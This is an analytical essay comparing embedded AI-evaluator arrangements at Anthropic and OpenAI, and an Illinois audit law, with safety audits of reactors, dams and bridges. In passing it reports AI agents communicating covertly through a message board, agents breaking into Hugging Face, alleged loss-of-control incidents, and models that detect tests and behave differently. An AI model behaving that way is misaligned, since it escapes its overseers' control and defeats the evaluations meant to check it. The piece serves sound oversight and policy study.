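Six METR employees have laptops and office space at Anthropic, and they can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity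 non-profit, for example, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its first four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, test AI models. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

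| Evaluator | What it examines | Duration | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | In place by October 2026 | Its own findings, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | One report at a time so far | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company's controls, and whether staff could tell | Four months | Two reports, with redactions |
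| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and it can give its complete findings, including those on internal models, to the board's safety committee.

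On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this looks like a level 1 audit with some of the level 2 documents. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to level 2. Neither comes near level 3, where auditors could examine whatever they chose.

Several evaluators avoid taking fees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. But Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, and the two companies were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question about independence, because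 OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that refusing a fee is only a partial remedy if the company still chooses its auditors. METR and Transluce would still need OpenAI's permission to do another review, even though they don't need its money.

### Would these checks have caught the industrial failures?

Boeing made MCAS stronger after assessing the original version. To address late changes like this, the Illinois law requires each company to explain in its framework when a modified model needs a new review. But the company writes that rule and applies it to its own changes, so it could make the same misjudgement as Boeing. A yearly auditor might notice the mistake only after the model's release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. At that pace, there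 would be about five releases for every audit.

Embedded evaluators are more likely to see a change in time, but only if they stay. A six-week pilot that ends in January will not cover a model the company modifies in March.

Flaws in original design choices are harder for reviews to catch. The reviewers at Oroville Dam accepted that the spillway stood on sound rock because earlier reviewers had said so. An AI company makes similar early choices in training, such as rewarding a model for passing a test without checking how it passed. Later testers see only the finished model and may have no sign that this happened.

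Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its framework. If the framework is too weak, a company could follow it perfectly and still be dangerous, just as a plant can meet its design basis and still be unsafe if that basis assumes too small a flood. The law requires companies to say how they take account of national and international standards, but few such standards exist.

OpenAI's pilots are more promising on this point. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can test versions of the model saved during the run. Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine the company's controls. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed, and objects that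 none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a check the Illinois auditors are supposed to make.

In the worst industrial failures and in OpenAI's July break-in, someone inside the company already had warnings. An auditor is most likely to learn of such warnings by talking to the people who noticed them.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI is more restrictive. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that no evaluator can read OpenAI's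 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm. One employee's account may be wrong, which is a fair reason for such a rule. But under the same terms at TEPCO in 2008, an engineer who was not on the list could have told an auditor about the tsunami calculation only with the company's knowledge.

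Employees may keep quiet even where the rules let them speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. The Illinois law will require anonymous reporting channels and forbid retaliation, which should help. These protections would have helped less at TEPCO, where senior managers already knew and did not act.

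The law's incident-reporting rules may also miss early warnings. According to Hunton, companies must report a model that deceives its developer to escape control if this happens "outside a controlled test" and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The OpenAI agents that responders found using a message board on 27 June were in a test, so a company might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

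None of the American arrangements deals fully with the problem at Davis-Besse, where the reactor kept running because nobody could prove that it was dangerous. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial answer from financial auditing, which is that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Stein and colleagues suggest that companies decide before an audit what they will do at each possible result. This is effectively a stop rule, and it would be much more useful if a regulator could enforce it.

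### What makes AI harder to audit

Dams change slowly, but even for them, FERC's ten-year interval between full assessments may be too long. An AI company can change how its product behaves in an afternoon by altering the standing instructions it gives the model or connecting it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes.

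AI reviews and audits would examine different things on different schedules. A company's management and safety culture might need a thorough assessment once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour for changes. Of these checks, Illinois requires outsiders to carry out only the yearly assessment.

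Auditors of AI also have little accident history to guide them. The NRC's risk rankings are based on decades of records about how often pumps and other parts fail. Nobody has similar figures for the ways a model might escape its controls, so an auditor trying to focus on the riskiest parts of an AI company has to rely mostly on judgement.

This difference may shrink, because AI companies are starting to accumulate something like the precursor events that the NRC studies. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an accusation, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but 80 events would be enough to start looking for patterns if companies described them all in the same way.

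The lack of settled standards is a harder problem. An NRC inspector can record a finding when a plant breaks a requirement that someone else wrote, but in Illinois the AI company will write much of what its auditor checks. A cautious company that makes detailed promises could therefore collect more violations than a careless one that promises little.

The nuclear industry also lacked complete standards when the Atomic Energy Commission let construction start before it had settled every safety question. Its experience suggests that reviews can go ahead without such standards, but that their absence is a reason to distrust a favourable result and to record which questions the reviewers left open.

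AI audits also face a difficulty with no close equivalent at a dam, because a developer that learns what an auditor's test contains can train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run tests where the company cannot watch. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps both the model and the test secret, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

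### What makes AI easier to audit

A model is a computer file, so two teams can examine identical copies at the same time without seeing each other's conclusions or shutting anything down. This avoids the practical obstacle at Davis-Besse, where the reactor had to be shut down before the nozzles could be inspected. It also makes repeat checks like those in Gujarat much cheaper.

Auditors can make a model fail as often as they like. Suppose it breaks an important rule once in every 1,000 tasks. If testers run 3,000 tasks, the chance that they see at least one failure is

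1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%.

Auditors can test an AI model 3,000 times, whereas engineers cannot test a spillway to destruction that often. But a popular model may carry out so many tasks that much rarer failures matter. If it breaks a rule once in a million tasks, 3,000 tests have only a 0.3% chance of revealing this, and customers who give it ten million tasks a day will see about ten failures daily.

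Copying the model also doesn't help if it detects the test, because every copy will detect it. The results will agree closely but all be wrong in the same way, as the Volkswagen tests were. Auditors must also have the version that customers use, because a copy without its filters and tools may be more or less dangerous than the product.

Records are the other big advantage. Much of what happens in a nuclear plant leaves no trace, and inspectors see only a sample of the rest. An AI company can store every message its agents send and every step of a training run, and software can search all of it. Such a search might have found every use of the message board in the weeks before the July break-in.

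The searches are not yet reliable, as METR found when it investigated the break-in, and even a good search can flag more transcripts than auditors can read in time. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts show something serious, and the software flags 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It has then missed ten serious cases and given the auditors about 10,000 false alarms to get through. Six people reading 50 transcripts a day each would need nearly seven working weeks, and by then the company may have released another model.

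This is a much better position than that of the Virginia bridge inspectors, who never looked at many of the welds. But only someone with access can make such a search. OpenAI is giving Transluce a large number of transcripts and METR the records of one training run. This material is still a sample that the company helped choose.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Comparisons between AI models and reactors warrant caution. A reactor does one job in one place, while a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs for people its developer has never met. Engineers can also use well-tested physics to calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will become, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights what it will do. A model therefore has nothing quite like a design basis, and an attempt to write one might produce a long document that falsely reassured people, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

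Another objection is that reviews would take too long. Under the 2025 executive order, the NRC has 18 months to decide on a new reactor. At OpenAI's recent pace, a company could release seven models in that time, and few people would still be using the reviewed model when the review ended. Delay would also do harm if a newer model is more useful or has better safeguards than the old one. The harm from AI so far has also been smaller in scale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face copied private code and data, whereas the dam collapse at Brumadinho killed 270 people.

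These are strong arguments against copying nuclear licensing in full. For the same reasons, we cannot use any of the figures from industry, such as the share of cracks that bridge inspectors found, to predict how many faults an AI auditor will find or prevent.

The objections are weaker against the lessons about people. The NRC approved Diablo Canyon while engineers were using the wrong drawing, and TEPCO's managers set aside their engineers' advice. In these cases, information did not reach the people who needed it, or those who had it were reluctant to act, and physics had little to do with either problem. Staff at an AI company can make the same mistakes, and OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May and June 2026 suggests that its staff already have.

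Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

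If all six METR staff worked at Anthropic full time, they would spend about 10,000 hours a year there, five times the hours of routine inspection that a typical two-reactor site received before the recent cuts. But NRC inspectors visit a plant that has changed little since the year before, and they have manuals that list what to check. They also work for an agency that can suspend the plant's licence. METR's staff can publish anything alarming they find at Anthropic, but the company decides whether to stop.
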